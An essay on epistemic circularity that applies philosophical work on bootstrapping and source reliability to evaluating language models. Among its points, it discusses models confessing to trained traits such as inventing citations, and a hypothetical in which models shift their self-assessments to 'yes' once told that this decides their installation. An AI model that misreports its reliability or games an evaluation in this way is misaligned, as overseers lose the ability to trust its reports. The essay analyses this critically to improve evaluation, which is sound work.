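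Douven and Kelp (2013), in *Proper bootstrapping*, call Weisberg's blanket rejection of this type of reasoning "unwarranted and unwelcome". They draw on an older discussion in the philosophy of science, where Clark Glymour, in *Theory and Evidence* (1980), used "bootstrapping" for a respectable practice. Scientists often cannot calculate a theoretical quantity without assuming part of the theory they are testing.

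According to the ideal gas law, the pressure of a gas multiplied by its volume equals a constant multiplied by its temperature. An experimenter who does not know the constant can measure a sample of gas once and use the law to calculate it. She can then heat the gas, measure again, and check whether the law still holds with the same constant. This tests the law even though she used the law to calculate the constant, because the second measurement could have contradicted it. The first measurement alone could not have contradicted the law, because she chose the constant to make it fit.

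Glymour required that the data could have come out so that the same calculations counted against the hypothesis. Douven and Kelp argue that modest restrictions on bootstrapping are enough to rule out Roxanne's reasoning. Melchior groups them with Titelbaum among those who think her procedure fails because it reaches the verdict "reliable" for good and bad gauges alike. On this approach, reasoning may support its own premises as long as it could also have counted against them.

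Weisberg could answer that No Feedback never ruled out the gas experiment. The two sets of measurements show that pressure times volume, divided by temperature, stayed the same, so they support the law without the calculated constant. If this answer is right, the rule is less severe than its critics think.

The milder restriction, in turn, is too easy to satisfy. Suppose Roxanne taps the glass before each reading and resolves to distrust the gauge if the needle jumps. Her procedure can now count against the gauge, but a gauge that always shows a quarter of a tank too much will pass the tapping test as easily as a perfect one. For a test to support trusting a source, some conceivable result must count against the source, and a bad source must be likely to produce that result.

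### Whether induction is to blame

Peter Kung and Masahiro Yamada also look for the fault in Roxanne's induction, the step from ten correct readings to a reliable gauge. A familiar restriction on induction is that a run of favourable cases supports a generalisation only if unfavourable ones could have turned up. Someone who catches 400 fish in a net with five-centimetre holes, and finds that all are longer than five centimetres, has learned nothing about whether the lake contains smaller fish. Under this restriction, Roxanne can keep each of her daily conclusions but cannot generalise from them, because her way of collecting cases could never have caught a wrong reading.

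Titelbaum gives a version of the story that does not use induction. Suppose Roxanne knows from the start that her gauge is either always right or always wrong. On the first day it reads "full", and she believes that the tank is full. She deduces that the gauge was right this time, so it is not always wrong and must always be right. Her conclusion is no more justified than in the inductive version, but she reached it without generalising, so a limit on induction cannot explain what went wrong.

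No Feedback does not help much here either. Once Roxanne has seen the needle at "full", the tank is full if the gauge is always right and not full if it is always wrong. The claim that the tank is full is therefore exactly as probable for her as the claim that the gauge is always right. If the second claim is not probable enough to accept, neither was the first, so her mistake came before any step that No Feedback might block.

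### Justification that does not reach the conclusion

Another explanation is that Roxanne's deductions are valid but give her no reason to believe what she deduces. Philosophers call this transmission failure. Barnett illustrates it with a wall that looks red. If the wall is red, then it is not a white wall with red light shining on it. But a person relying only on how the wall looks can't rule out trick lighting by deducing this, since a white wall under red light would look the same. She needs some other reason to discount the lighting before she can trust what she sees.

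Bondy, in *Epistemic Circularity, Reliabilism, and Transmission Failure*, argues that every epistemically circular argument fails in this way. If Roxanne has no prior reason to think her gauge is reliable, its readings give her none, because unreliable gauges give readings too. If she does have a prior reason, her justification comes from that reason, and the circular argument adds nothing to it.

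Bondy backs this up with a principle about evidence. Data can justify a belief only if it is not unreasonable to think that the belief is true in most nearby situations where the data look the same. What he sees and feels can justify his belief that he is typing on a laptop, because in most nearby situations where things look and feel like that, he is at a laptop. They can't justify the belief that he is at a desktop computer. He counts a belief as unreasonable if there is a strong reason to doubt it that nothing else removes. His argument then runs as follows:

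1. Many unreliable sources, such as crystal balls and tea leaves, can produce perfect circular records in their own favour.
2. This is a strong reason to doubt that a source with such a record is reliable in most nearby situations.
3. Nothing else removes the doubt.
4. So nobody can justify a belief in a source's reliability by a circular argument.

The weak point is the move from the first line to the second. Unlike crystal balls, most fuel gauges work, so a reliabilist could say that in most nearby situations where Roxanne compiles a perfect record, her gauge is sound. Bondy can reply that this appeals to general knowledge about fuel gauges, and if Roxanne had that knowledge she would not need the record. I think the reply succeeds, though it depends more on his simpler point about prior reasons than on the principle.

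Transmission failure doesn't explain how Roxanne could be justified in believing what her gauge reads. People can usually discount trick lighting because they know from long experience that it is rare, but Roxanne has no comparable evidence that her gauge is reliable. If she is justified in believing that the tank is full, we have to explain where her justification for trusting the gauge comes from, or accept that she doesn't need any.

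### Barnett's chain

Barnett makes this problem precise by setting out her reasoning as a chain:

1. On Day One, Roxanne justifiably believes that the tank is full.
2. If so, she justifiably believes that the gauge was correct on Day One.
3. If so, she justifiably believes that the gauge made no errors on Days One through Ten.
4. If so, she justifiably believes that the gauge is reliable.

Anyone who thinks she may trust the individual readings but may not conclude that the gauge is reliable must accept the first claim and reject one of the others. Barnett argues that each rejection has serious drawbacks.

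Transmission failure would show only that Roxanne can't get her justification for "the gauge was correct" by inferring it from "the tank is full". To deny that she has any justification for it, one must reject a weaker principle, closure. According to closure, if a person justifiably believes something and can see that something else follows from it, she has justification for the second thing too, wherever that justification comes from. Without closure, Roxanne could believe that the tank is full, see that the gauge reads "full", and rightly keep an open mind about whether the reading matches the tank. Barnett finds it hard to see how that could be reasonable. One could instead say that belief, disbelief and an open mind are all wrong for her, but then she can't avoid being unreasonable.

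Titelbaum describes a better-motivated way to give up closure, which is to treat justification as relative to the alternatives a person is considering. When Roxanne asks how much fuel she has, the alternatives are a full tank with a full reading, a half-full tank with a half-full reading, and so on. When she asks whether the gauge is reliable, mismatches between tank and reading become alternatives as well, and what justified her before no longer does. This stops the inference and explains why the question about the gauge feels like a new one. The drawback is that she can be justified in holding each of two beliefs without being justified in combining them.

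Small risks of error add up, but ten readings are too few for this to justify rejecting the third claim. If Roxanne can be 99% sure of each reading, the chance that at least one is wrong is no more than 10%. The risk is much greater in a long book, where an author may have good grounds for every sentence and still expect that one of them is mistaken.

That leaves the fourth claim, the induction. Suppose the gauge gives one of five possible readings at random each day. It has a one in five chance of being right on any given day, so its chance of being right ten days running is one in 5¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 million. Barnett compares this with a gauge that is wrong 99.99999% of the time. Roxanne would have to check such a gauge every day for 19,000 years to have an even chance of seeing it right once. So if she may believe that her gauge was correct even on the first day, she can hardly keep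 an open mind about whether it is that bad. A random gauge is about as unlikely to be right ten days running, so if she may believe that her gauge made no errors in ten days, she can hardly keep an open mind about whether it is random.

If Roxanne has good grounds for believing that there were no errors, the odds against a random gauge are as long as Barnett makes them. Someone who wants to limit induction will object that this figure means little when she had no way of detecting an error. That is true, but it is an objection to believing that there were no errors.

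So he rejects the first claim, as his rule about outside sources requires. On this view, taking an untested source's word about its own reliability is wrong, but no more so than taking its word about the fuel, the weather or anything else. The explanation also covers the case of the gauge that is always right or always wrong, which neither a limit on induction nor No Feedback explains.

Applying Barnett's rule to eyesight and memory would bring back Van Cleve's choice between bootstrapping and scepticism. *Method Coherence and Epistemic Circularity* offers reliabilists a related remedy, which requires a person to have appropriately tested a method of forming beliefs against their other methods. Roxanne does not meet this requirement because she has never compared the gauge with anything else. A person with several methods can meet it, although two methods with the same fault could each pass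 a test against the other.

Barnett's diagnosis is the most convincing for instruments, which people can check in other ways. But it does not describe what a proper investigation would look like, and Titelbaum's conditions are more useful for that.

### Naming the unfavourable result in advance

These conditions concern what a person knows before she starts, so someone testing a language model can apply them before running anything. She first writes down which result would count against the claim that the model is reliable, because almost any result is easy to interpret favorably afterwards. If she can't think of such a result, she is about to run a no-lose investigation and should design a different one.

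Suppose a hospital pharmacy wants to know whether a model answers questions about drug interactions reliably. A technician collects 300 of its answers and follows each with "Are you sure?" The model confirms 270 answers and changes 30. The pharmacy records 270 confirmed answers and 30 errors that the model corrected, and decides to use it. If the model had changed none, the pharmacy would have called it consistently right, and if it had changed 100, unusually careful. Like the King with Giacomo, the pharmacy would have counted any result in the model's favor, so the technician could not have said beforehand what a bad result would be. The report would look the same even if 60 of the 270 "confirmed" answers were dangerously wrong.

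The fix is simple but tedious. A pharmacist looks up all 300 questions in a reference work, and the pharmacy decides in advance not to use the model if more than three of its final answers are wrong. The model can now fail the test, though the limit of three is debatable.

*Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) describes an experiment that could have produced a result unfavorable to the model. Researchers had a model answer questions from a dataset and then asked it whether each answer was true. They compared these verdicts with the correct answers, using a score on which random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect separation of right answers from wrong ones gets 1. A score near 0.5 would have counted against the claim that the model can tell which of its answers are right, and this could have been specified before the experiment began. The model scored 0.74. A classifier that the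 researchers had trained to spot errors from the model's internal states scored 0.85. The model's verdicts were therefore informative, but the researchers could detect its errors better without asking it.

Tests with this design sometimes produce results unfavorable to the model. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) examined whether models could use their own stated confidence to abandon faulty lines of reasoning, and concluded that stated confidence is unreliable for that purpose.

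Titelbaum suggests that a check may be independent partly because the person can notice when its result counts against the claim. That ability isn't enough, as Roxanne's tapping on the glass showed. A team that grades a model against its own earlier answers could write down beforehand that agreement below 95% will count against the model's reliability. A model that answers at random would fail this test, but one that repeats its mistakes would pass.

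So the evaluator should add a second line estimating how a bad model would do on the test. If a model that is right 60% of the time would probably get the same result as one that is right 98% of the time, she can skip the test.

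## How much a claim about oneself should count, in probabilities

An evaluator who compares how a good model and a bad one would do on a test is estimating a likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio of a statement is how probable the statement is if the source is reliable, divided by how probable it is if the source is not. With Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, a person can use this ratio to work out how far to change their mind on hearing the statement:

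odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 75% is the same as odds of 3 to 1.

The rule works for any claim and any evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) applies it to deaths in the United States in 2000. About 2.4 million of 275 million Americans died that year, so the odds that a randomly chosen person died were about 1 to 114. Of those who died, 57% were 75 or older, compared with 5.6% of those who survived, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 10. Someone who learns that the person was at least 75 should therefore raise the odds to about 1 to 11, a probability of 8%, which is still low because the initial odds were so low.

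Suppose a clinic thinks there is a 50% chance that a model reads laboratory reports reliably. It asks the model, which says that it does. If a reliable model would give that answer 90% of the time and an unreliable one 60% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, and the clinic should raise its probability from 50% to 60%. To estimate those two response rates, someone has to sort models into reliable and unreliable ones without relying on what the models say about themselves, then record how often each group gives that answer.

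### Confidence short of belief

Barnett used his chain of beliefs about Roxanne to argue that she is not entitled to believe her untested gauge. But he thinks she could rightly ignore it only if she had reason to think its readings were no more accurate than chance. He proposes that her confidence in a reading should equal the gauge's expected reliability. In *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers* (2009), Roger White, who arrived at the term "expected reliability" independently, compares using other people's beliefs in this way to reading a thermometer.

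If a source is equally likely to be perfect or guessing at random on yes-or-no questions, there is a 50% chance that it is perfect and will answer correctly, and a 25% chance that it is guessing and will answer correctly anyway. Its expected reliability is therefore 75%. If the source predicts rain tomorrow, a listener with no other information should be 75% confident of rain.

This rule covers only what Barnett calls neutral testimony, where a "yes" from the source is as likely to be true as a "no". Testimony may fail to be neutral because one answer was more probable from the start. If the same source says a patient has a disease that affects one patient in ten, the odds rise from 1:9 to 3:9, a probability of only 25%. A source may also make more mistakes in one direction, like a medical test that gives more false positives than false negatives.

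Anyone more confident than the rule allows is bootstrapping on a small scale. Suppose a user assigns a 90% probability to every answer from the perfect-or-guessing source. Over a long series of questions, a perfect source will get everything right and a guessing one about half. To expect 90% of the answers to be right, the user must put the chance that the source is perfect at 80%, despite having started at 50% and checked nothing.

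Charles, who took his barometer's hundred readings as certain, made the same mistake. If the barometer is equally likely to be 100% or 95% reliable, its expected reliability is 97.5%, which is high enough for Charles to believe each reading but not to be certain of it. A barometer that is 95% reliable has a 0.6% chance of getting all hundred readings right, so he should put the chance that they are all right at 50.3%. Nearly all of that comes from the 50% chance he already gave to the barometer being perfect, so he can't use the record to raise that 50%.

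The rule is more controversial when people apply it to their own judgement. *A Dilemma for Calibrationism* (Schoenfield, 2015) discusses a pilot who calculates that there is enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Ground control then warns that lack of oxygen impairs reasoning at that altitude, and that people there get such calculations right only half the time. Many philosophers think the pilot's confidence should drop to 50%. The pilot might reply that the calculation shows there is enough fuel, so it must be one of the correct ones. To block that reply, defenders of the rule add that people must estimate their reliability without relying on the reasoning in question, a condition that bootstrapping also violates.

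Schoenfield objects that a rule of this kind makes it too easy to be rational. A person who badly misjudged the evidence, but had good reason to think themselves reliable, could rationally keep the resulting belief whatever the evidence supported. I don't think this weakens the rule much for outside sources, because a driver who can see only the gauge hasn't misjudged any other evidence. But if a model sets out its evidence and the user is competent to assess it, the user should assess it rather than rely only on the model's average reliability.

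### Vouching for oneself and vouching for another

Barnett then asks whether a source's word about itself deserves less confidence than its word about other things. In his example, Carol visits an island where everyone is either a knight, who always answers correctly, or a fool, who guesses. An islander, A, tells her that another islander, B, is a knight, and then that A is a knight too. Before A speaks, each has an even chance of being a knight, independently of the other.

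A is no less reliable about A than about B, so it is tempting to give both claims the same 75%. But the likelihood ratios differ when we take each claim on its own:

- If B is a knight, there is a 75% chance that A will say so. If B is a fool, there is a 25% chance that A will call B a knight. The ratio is 3, and Carol should be 75% confident that B is a knight.
- If A is a knight, A is certain to claim to be one. If A is a fool, there is a 50% chance of the same claim. The ratio is 2, and Carol should be only 67% confident that A is a knight.

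To see where the gap comes from, imagine that Carol puts both questions to 400 islanders, half of them knights, and gets exactly the average results:

| Question | True "yes" | False "yes" | True "no" | False "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is B a knight? | 150 | 50 | 150 | 50 |
| Are you a knight? | 200 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Fools make all 100 of the islanders' errors on each question. When a fool is wrong about someone else, the error can be a "yes" or a "no". But a fool who is wrong about themselves must have claimed to be a knight, so every error on that question is a "yes". Barnett calls this selection bias. The fools choose their answers at random, so vanity plays no part. The bias also makes a "no" more credible, to the point that anyone on this island who admits to being a fool is certainly right.

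Barnett regards selection bias as a statistical complication and not as a sign of vicious circularity, and he points out that it can run the other way. Let q be the probability, before anyone speaks, that an islander is a knight. A's claim to be a knight doubles the odds whatever q is. A's claim that B is a knight multiplies the odds by (1 + q)/(1 − q), because A has a probability of (1 + q)/2 of being right about B and (1 − q)/2 of being wrong. The two factors are equal when q is one third:

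| Chance of being a knight beforehand | Expected reliability | Chance that A is a knight, after A claims to be one | Chance that B is a knight, after A says so |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | 18% | 12% |
| 33% | 67% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 75% | 67% | 75% |
| 80% | 90% | 89% | 97% |

When knights are rare, A's opinion of B is mostly guesswork. A's claim to be a knight still doubles the odds that A is one, because every knight makes that claim and only half the fools do. So a claim about oneself counts for more than a claim about someone else only when the source was probably unreliable to begin with. In a preprint of his paper, Barnett says the reversal happens above an expected reliability of 5/6, but this must be a slip, as the bottom row of the table shows.

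### When the source may be a liar

Carol learned something from A's "yes", since a fool might have answered "no". The philosopher Keith DeRose defended Descartes on similar grounds. When we use a faculty to examine itself, we might find that it is unreliable, so a favourable result has some value. Barnett replies that the value is often too small to justify belief, as it was for Carol. He adds that Descartes worried that a demon had made his reason go systematically wrong, and using such a faculty to examine itself would also give a favourable result.

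To put numbers on this, suppose a source is equally likely to be 100%, 50% or 0% reliable, and someone asks it whether it is 100% reliable. A perfect source will truthfully say yes. A source that is always wrong will say yes too, because the true answer is no. A source that guesses will say yes half the time. Here is the effect of a "yes":

| Reliability | Chance beforehand | Chance of saying "yes" | Chance after a "yes" |
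|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 33% | 100% | 40% |
| 50% | 33% | 50% | 20% |
| 0% | 33% | 100% | 40% |

The source's expected reliability was 50% before it answered "yes" and is still 50% afterwards (40% of 100%, plus 20% of 50%). A "no" would prove that the source was guessing, so its expected reliability would again be 50%. Neither answer affects how far one should trust the source's next statement.

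Barnett shows that this holds much more widely. If the probabilities of a source's possible reliabilities are symmetric around 50%, almost no favourable claim the source makes about itself can raise its expected reliability. The exceptions are contrived. For example, suppose the possibilities are 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%, all equally likely, and the source claims to be 100%, 80% or 0% reliable. A source that is always wrong could not make this claim, because the claim would be true. The expected reliability therefore rises from 50% to about 63%.

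Few people would start by thinking that a chatbot is as likely to be always wrong as always right. Suppose the chances are 45% that a source is perfect, 45% that it guesses and 10% that it is always wrong. If it answers "yes" when asked whether it is reliable, its expected reliability rises from 67.5% to 72.6%. The assurance now has some value, but it also raises the chance that the source is always wrong, from 10% to 13%. A model could also be always wrong on just one subject, such as its own weaknesses, and an excellent record in chemistry would not reveal this.

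A listener who knew that a source was always wrong could reverse its answers, but this is difficult to find out without independent checks. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, simulated reasoners who each received ten reports from one source on whether a claim was true. After each report, they adjusted their confidence in both the claim and the source. The reasoners began by mildly trusting the source, with an expected reliability of about two thirds, and had no other information about the claim.

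Some of these reasoners could represent the possibility of a systematic liar but failed to detect one. They could not distinguish a steady run of false reports from a steady run of true ones. Their final beliefs were hardly more accurate than those of reasoners who never adjusted their trust. They did better when Merdes and colleagues told them how often claims of that sort were true, but they still missed many liars.

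### A system trained to say yes

Developers can train a model to favour a particular answer, unlike the fools on Carol's island, who toss a coin. Merdes and colleagues describe a formal model by Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann that can represent such a bias. In it, a source is either perfectly reliable or a "randomiser", which says yes with a fixed probability whatever the facts are. This probability is 50% in the standard version, and raising it represents a bias towards "yes".

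Bovens and Hartmann assume that the truth of a claim is independent of the reliability of its source. A claim about one's own reliability breaks this assumption, but we can adapt the idea. Suppose that a reliable source always says it is reliable, and an unreliable one says so with probability *a*. The likelihood ratio of the assurance is then 1/*a*. If an unreliable source answers by tossing a coin, *a* is 50% and the ratio is 2, as it was for Carol. If *a* is 90%, the ratio is about 1.1. If *a* is 100%, the ratio is 1, and the listener's confidence in the source stays the same, whether it was 50% or 5%.

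The assurance may still be true, and the developers may not have intended to deceive anyone. A long and thoughtful assurance is no better evidence of reliability than a short one if unreliable models produce equally long and thoughtful ones.

A bias toward saying yes weakens a source's testimony about itself more than its testimony about other things. Suppose a source has an even chance of being reliable, and says yes to everything if it is not. If it is asked whether it is raining, its "yes" still doubles the odds of rain, because a reliable source would have said no if it were dry. If it is asked whether it is reliable, it says yes either way, so the answer leaves the odds unchanged.

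### Why an admission can count for more

Real models sometimes say they are unreliable. Suppose reliable models claim to be reliable 98% of the time and unreliable ones do so 96% of the time. If someone starts with a 50% probability that a model is reliable, its claim to be reliable raises that probability to 50.5%. Reliable models say they are unreliable 2% of the time and unreliable ones 4% of the time, so that answer halves the odds that the model is reliable and lowers the probability to 33%.

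In general, Bayes' rule implies that people can't expect, before asking a question, that the answer will on average make them more confident. If they did expect that, they should already be more confident. In the example, a 97% chance of confidence rising by half a percentage point balances a 3% chance of it falling by nearly 17 points. If one answer is almost certain, it can't change confidence much, and any large change has to come from the other answer.

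An admission has this weight only if good models rarely make it. *Did you lie?* (2026) measured how often three openly available models confessed to traits that nobody had trained them to have, such as inventing citations and promoting themselves. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct confessed in response to 17.5% to 20% of the 40 questions about each of four traits. For two of Alibaba's Qwen models, the rate was between zero and 2.5%.

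These rates make a large difference to what a confession is worth. To apply Bayes' rule here, we take the claim to be that the model has the trait, and divide the chance of a confession if it does by the chance if it doesn't. Suppose that there is a 10% chance that a model has the trait, and that models with the trait confess 60% of the time:

| Rate of false confessions | Likelihood ratio | Chance of the trait after a confession |
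|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3 | 25% |
| 2.5% | 24 | 73% |

An auditor should therefore treat the same sentence as a weak hint from one model and as fairly strong evidence from another. The measured rates are rough, since 2.5% is one confession in 40. Some confessions to inventing citations were counted as false but may have been accurate, because language models often invent citations without any special training.

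Developers can remove the evidential advantage of admissions by rewarding modesty. If every model, reliable or not, says that it may be unreliable, that admission also has a likelihood ratio of 1.

### Ten assurances

If one assurance is weak evidence, a user might ask ten times. On Carol's island this would work well if fools tossed a new coin for each answer. A knight would say yes all ten times, and a fool would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing so, so ten assurances would raise the odds that the speaker is a knight from even to 1,024 to 1.

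But suppose that a fool tosses the coin once and then repeats the same answer. Once A has said yes, the other nine answers are certain to be yes whether A is a knight or a fool, so each has a likelihood ratio of 1. The ten answers together have a ratio of 2, the same as the first alone.

If half of unreliable models always answer "yes" when asked whether they are reliable, because of their training, and the other half answer at random each time, one "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 1.33 and ten together have a ratio of just under 2. Repeating the question gradually rules out the models that answer at random, but it can't rule out those that always say yes, so no number of repetitions can raise the ratio above 2. If nine tenths of unreliable models always said yes, the limit would be about 1.1.

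Ten answers from one language model are much closer to the repeated coin than to ten new coins. The model has the same parameters each time, and usually only the random choice among likely words varies. Rewording the question may change the answer, but a habit acquired in training will probably persist.

A listener who adjusts step by step can easily overcount these answers. Merdes and colleagues warn of this when a reasoner treats the conclusions drawn from one report as the starting point for the next. Their formulas make it possible to follow an example. Suppose that a claim and the reliability of its source both begin at 50%, and an unreliable source says yes half the time. The source asserts the claim three times:

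| Reports so far | Chance that the claim is true | Chance that the source is reliable |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| One | 75% | 50% |
| Two | 90% | 60% |
| Three | 97% | 73% |

The second report makes the source look more reliable because it agrees with a belief that the first report produced. Considering all three reports together, with a new coin toss for each, gives the claim a probability of 90%, not 97%. If the source was only repeating itself, the probabilities should stay where they were after the first report, at 75% for the claim and 50% for the source's reliability.

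### What the calculation takes for granted

Each of these calculations needs a starting probability that the source is reliable, called the prior, which Bayes' rule doesn't supply. If one person starts at 10% and another at 90%, and both hear an assurance with a likelihood ratio of 2, they end at 18% and 95%. They still disagree about whether to use the source, and further assurances may not help, for the reasons just given.

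Independent checks would quickly bring their estimates together. Suppose again that the source is either perfect or guessing, and that someone checks its answers to ten yes-or-no questions. If the source got all ten right, the odds that it is perfect rise by a factor of 1,024. The person who began at 10% is now at 99%, and the other is above 99.9%. One wrong answer would have shown both of them that it wasn't perfect. In practice sources are seldom either perfect or guessing, so it takes many more questions to tell a model that is right 95% of the time from one that is right 90% of the time.

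Merdes and colleagues conclude that neither of the main formal models they tested can accurately estimate a source's reliability when nobody knows whether its past claims were true. When a reasoner considers all the reports together, as probability theory requires, their initial opinion of the source's reliability still affects their final belief, however many reports arrive. Merdes and colleagues contrast this with medical tests, which go through extensive trials before they are sold, so doctors don't have to learn how reliable a test is by using it on their own patients. Someone who uses a language model for an unusual task may have no such trials to rely on, and a prior borrowed from a different task may be badly wrong.

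The calculations also assume that the chance of each answer doesn't depend on how the answer will be used. But a model's output can depend on anything in its prompt, including a statement of that use. Suppose a hospital has access to 100 models, and careful testing has shown that 50 read scans reliably and 50 do not. When the hospital asks the models whether they are reliable, 45 of the reliable ones and 15 of the unreliable ones answer yes, a likelihood ratio of 3. It then asks again, adding that it will install only models that answer yes. Now 48 of the reliable ones and 46 of the unreliable ones answer yes, and the ratio falls to 1.04.

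When deciding what to install, the hospital should use 1.04 even if it leaves out the added sentence, unless it has reason to think the models can't infer the purpose from the rest of the prompt. It may also have to lower its prior. Once suppliers learn that the hospital asks this question, they can train weak models to say yes and offer them for sale, so a smaller proportion of the models on offer may be reliable. The size of that drop depends on the suppliers, and the hospital can't calculate it from anything the models say.

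## What consistency and agreement can show without an answer key

If a model answers on Monday that a drug is safe in pregnancy and on Tuesday that it is not, one of the answers is false. A reader can tell this without knowing anything about the drug or trusting either answer. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions twice and changes its answer to 12 of them. Each of those 12 pairs contains one wrong answer, so the model's accuracy over the 200 answers is at most 94%. If it had changed none of its answers, its accuracy could have been anything from 0% to 100%. Models tend to repeat their answers, as *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found with seven openly available ones, so asking again is a weak test.

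Asking different questions with logically connected answers is a better test than repeating the same question. It can even expose a source that is wrong about everything. Suppose that A is true and B is false. The source will deny A but affirm "A and B", because that claim is false, and so contradict itself. But a source that treats the plot of a novel as history can pass every test of this kind, because its answers can be consistent without being true.

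### Programs that test themselves

Consistency can prove much more when the tester knows how the right answers are related. In 1989 the computer scientists Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan introduced program checkers, which test whether a program's output on a particular input is correct. According to a grant summary on Grantome, the checker does this by running the same program on several related inputs, even though the program may make mistakes.

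In one example, a program has to decide whether two diagrams of dots joined by lines show the same network with the dots relabelled, and it answers that they do not. To test this answer, a checker secretly tosses a coin to pick one diagram, shuffles its labels, and asks the program whether the result matches the first diagram. If the networks differ, a correct program will always get this right. If they are the same, the shuffled diagram doesn't reveal which one was picked, so the program has only a 50% chance of answering correctly each time. A program that wrongly called the networks different would pass 20 rounds less than once in a million attempts.

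Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld went on to design self-testers, which estimate how often a program is right over all its inputs. Consider a program P that should multiply a number by 7 and give the remainder after division by 101. The inputs run from 0 to 100, and sums wrap round in the same way, so 60 + 50 counts as 9. Multiplication by 7 is additive, meaning that multiplying two numbers separately and adding the results gives the same answer as multiplying their sum. The tester picks x and y at random and checks whether

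P(x) + P(y) = P(x + y)

If P is wrong on a scattered 10% of inputs, about 27% of trials will involve at least one wrong output, and most of those trials will fail. A program that passes nearly every time must therefore match some additive function on most inputs.

It may be the wrong additive function, though. A program that always returns 0 passes every trial, because 0 + 0 = 0, and so does one that multiplies by 8. The tester needs a second relation, which compares neighbouring inputs:

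P(x + 1) = P(x) + 7

The program that returns 0 and the one that multiplies by 8 both fail the second relation every time. Every additive function here multiplies its input by some fixed number, and this relation holds only if that number is 7.

*A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) gives the number of trials needed to test a program that multiplies any two numbers and returns the remainder. If the tester runs about 6,900 trials of the first relation and 192 of the second, a program that is wrong on at least 1 in 16 inputs will fail with a probability of at least 99%, and one wrong on no more than 1 in 864 will pass with the same probability. A program with an error rate between these two may pass or fail.

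A program that passes can also help correct its own errors. Suppose P always gives the wrong answer for 40. The user can split 40 into two random parts, such as 13 and 27, and add P(13) = 91 and P(27) = 88 modulo 101 to get 78, the right answer. If P is wrong on at most 1 in 16 inputs, each split has at least a 7 in 8 chance of giving the right answer. The user repeats this with new splits and takes the most common result.

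A bad program would probably fail this test, unlike Roxanne's gauge when she checks it against its own readings. The tester assumes that the right function obeys both relations, which a mathematician can prove without running P, and that someone can add reliably, but doesn't assume that any output is correct. The tester also assumes that P handles test inputs like any others. Random inputs make this last assumption safer because nothing marks them as a test, whereas the question "Are you reliable?" is obviously one.

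A self-tester does not compute the function that P is meant to compute, so it avoids a risk of comparing P with a second program for the same task. Warmbrand warns that a mistake in one program may well recur in the other.

A user could test a language model's arithmetic this way, but the answers to most questions people ask a model have no such relations to each other. A tenant who asks about a notice period can't work out the right answer by adding the answers to two random questions about other tenancies.

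### Accuracy from agreement

When the questions aren't usefully related to each other, one can ask several sources the same question. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, did this for medical records, where several observers may report the same fact about a patient and nobody knows the truth. Their method starts with a provisional answer key, such as the majority view. It estimates each observer's error rates against that key, then revises the key to give more weight to the observers who look more accurate. It repeats these two steps until the estimates settle.

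The answer key thus comes from the observers' own answers, but any one observer can still score poorly because the key also depends on the others' answers. The standard version of the method assumes that, among items with the same true answer, an error by one observer doesn't make an error by another more likely.

Platanios, Blum and Mitchell's *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (2014) gave an exact solution for three judges. Suppose the judges answer yes-or-no questions, make independent errors, and are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the first two agree on 74% of items (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). The first and third agree on 66%, and the second and third on 62%.

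Someone who knows only these three percentages can work back to the accuracies. Call a judge's accuracy minus their error rate their edge, so a judge who is right 90% of the time has an edge of 0.8. For independent judges, twice the agreement rate minus 1 equals the product of their edges:

- first and second: 2 × 0.74 − 1 = 0.48
- first and third: 2 × 0.66 − 1 = 0.32
- second and third: 2 × 0.62 − 1 = 0.24

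Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives 0.64, the square of the first judge's edge, so the edge is 0.8 and the accuracy is 90%. Dividing 0.48 and 0.32 by 0.8 gives edges of 0.6 and 0.4 for the other two judges, or accuracies of 80% and 70%.

But 0.64 has another square root, −0.8. With that root, the edges are −0.8, −0.6 and −0.4, and the accuracies are 10%, 20% and 30%. Three such judges would agree exactly as often as judges with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, because two judges who both get a yes-or-no question wrong have given the same answer. Asking more questions without known answers won't show which set of accuracies is correct.

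Platanios and colleagues exclude this second solution by assuming that every judge does better than chance, which they call very reasonable. It usually is, but the judges' reliability is what is under investigation, so someone who accepts the assumption because the judges say so is arguing in a circle. Avoiding the circle takes little checking. If someone looks up five answers and finds that the first judge got them all right, that result is 59,049 times as probable if the judge is 90% accurate as if it is 10% accurate.

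Independence is much harder to secure. Three identical copies of a model agree on 100% of items whether the model is right 95% or 55% of the time, and the formula gives all three an accuracy of 100%. Mixing copies with an independent judge can be worse than using copies alone. Suppose that two copies are right 70% of the time and a third, independent judge is right 90% of the time. The copies always agree, and each agrees with the third judge on 66% of items:

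| Judge | True accuracy | Accuracy by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | 70% | 100% |
| Copy 2 | 70% | 100% |
| Independent judge | 90% | 66% |

The best judge ranks last because the copies outvote it. Torrance (1994) found the same pattern in tests for disease, where such methods usually underestimated the error rates of dependent observers and overestimated those of independent ones.

Platanios and colleagues found that independence failed badly when they tried their formula on NELL, a system that sorts noun phrases from the web into categories such as cities and rivers. Its designers had tried to make its classifiers err independently by giving each one different evidence, such as the adjectives or the verbs near a phrase. Pairs of classifiers still made joint errors about eight or nine times as often as independent ones would have. The formula's estimates of the error rates were off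 by 2.8 percentage points on average, and some fell outside the possible range.

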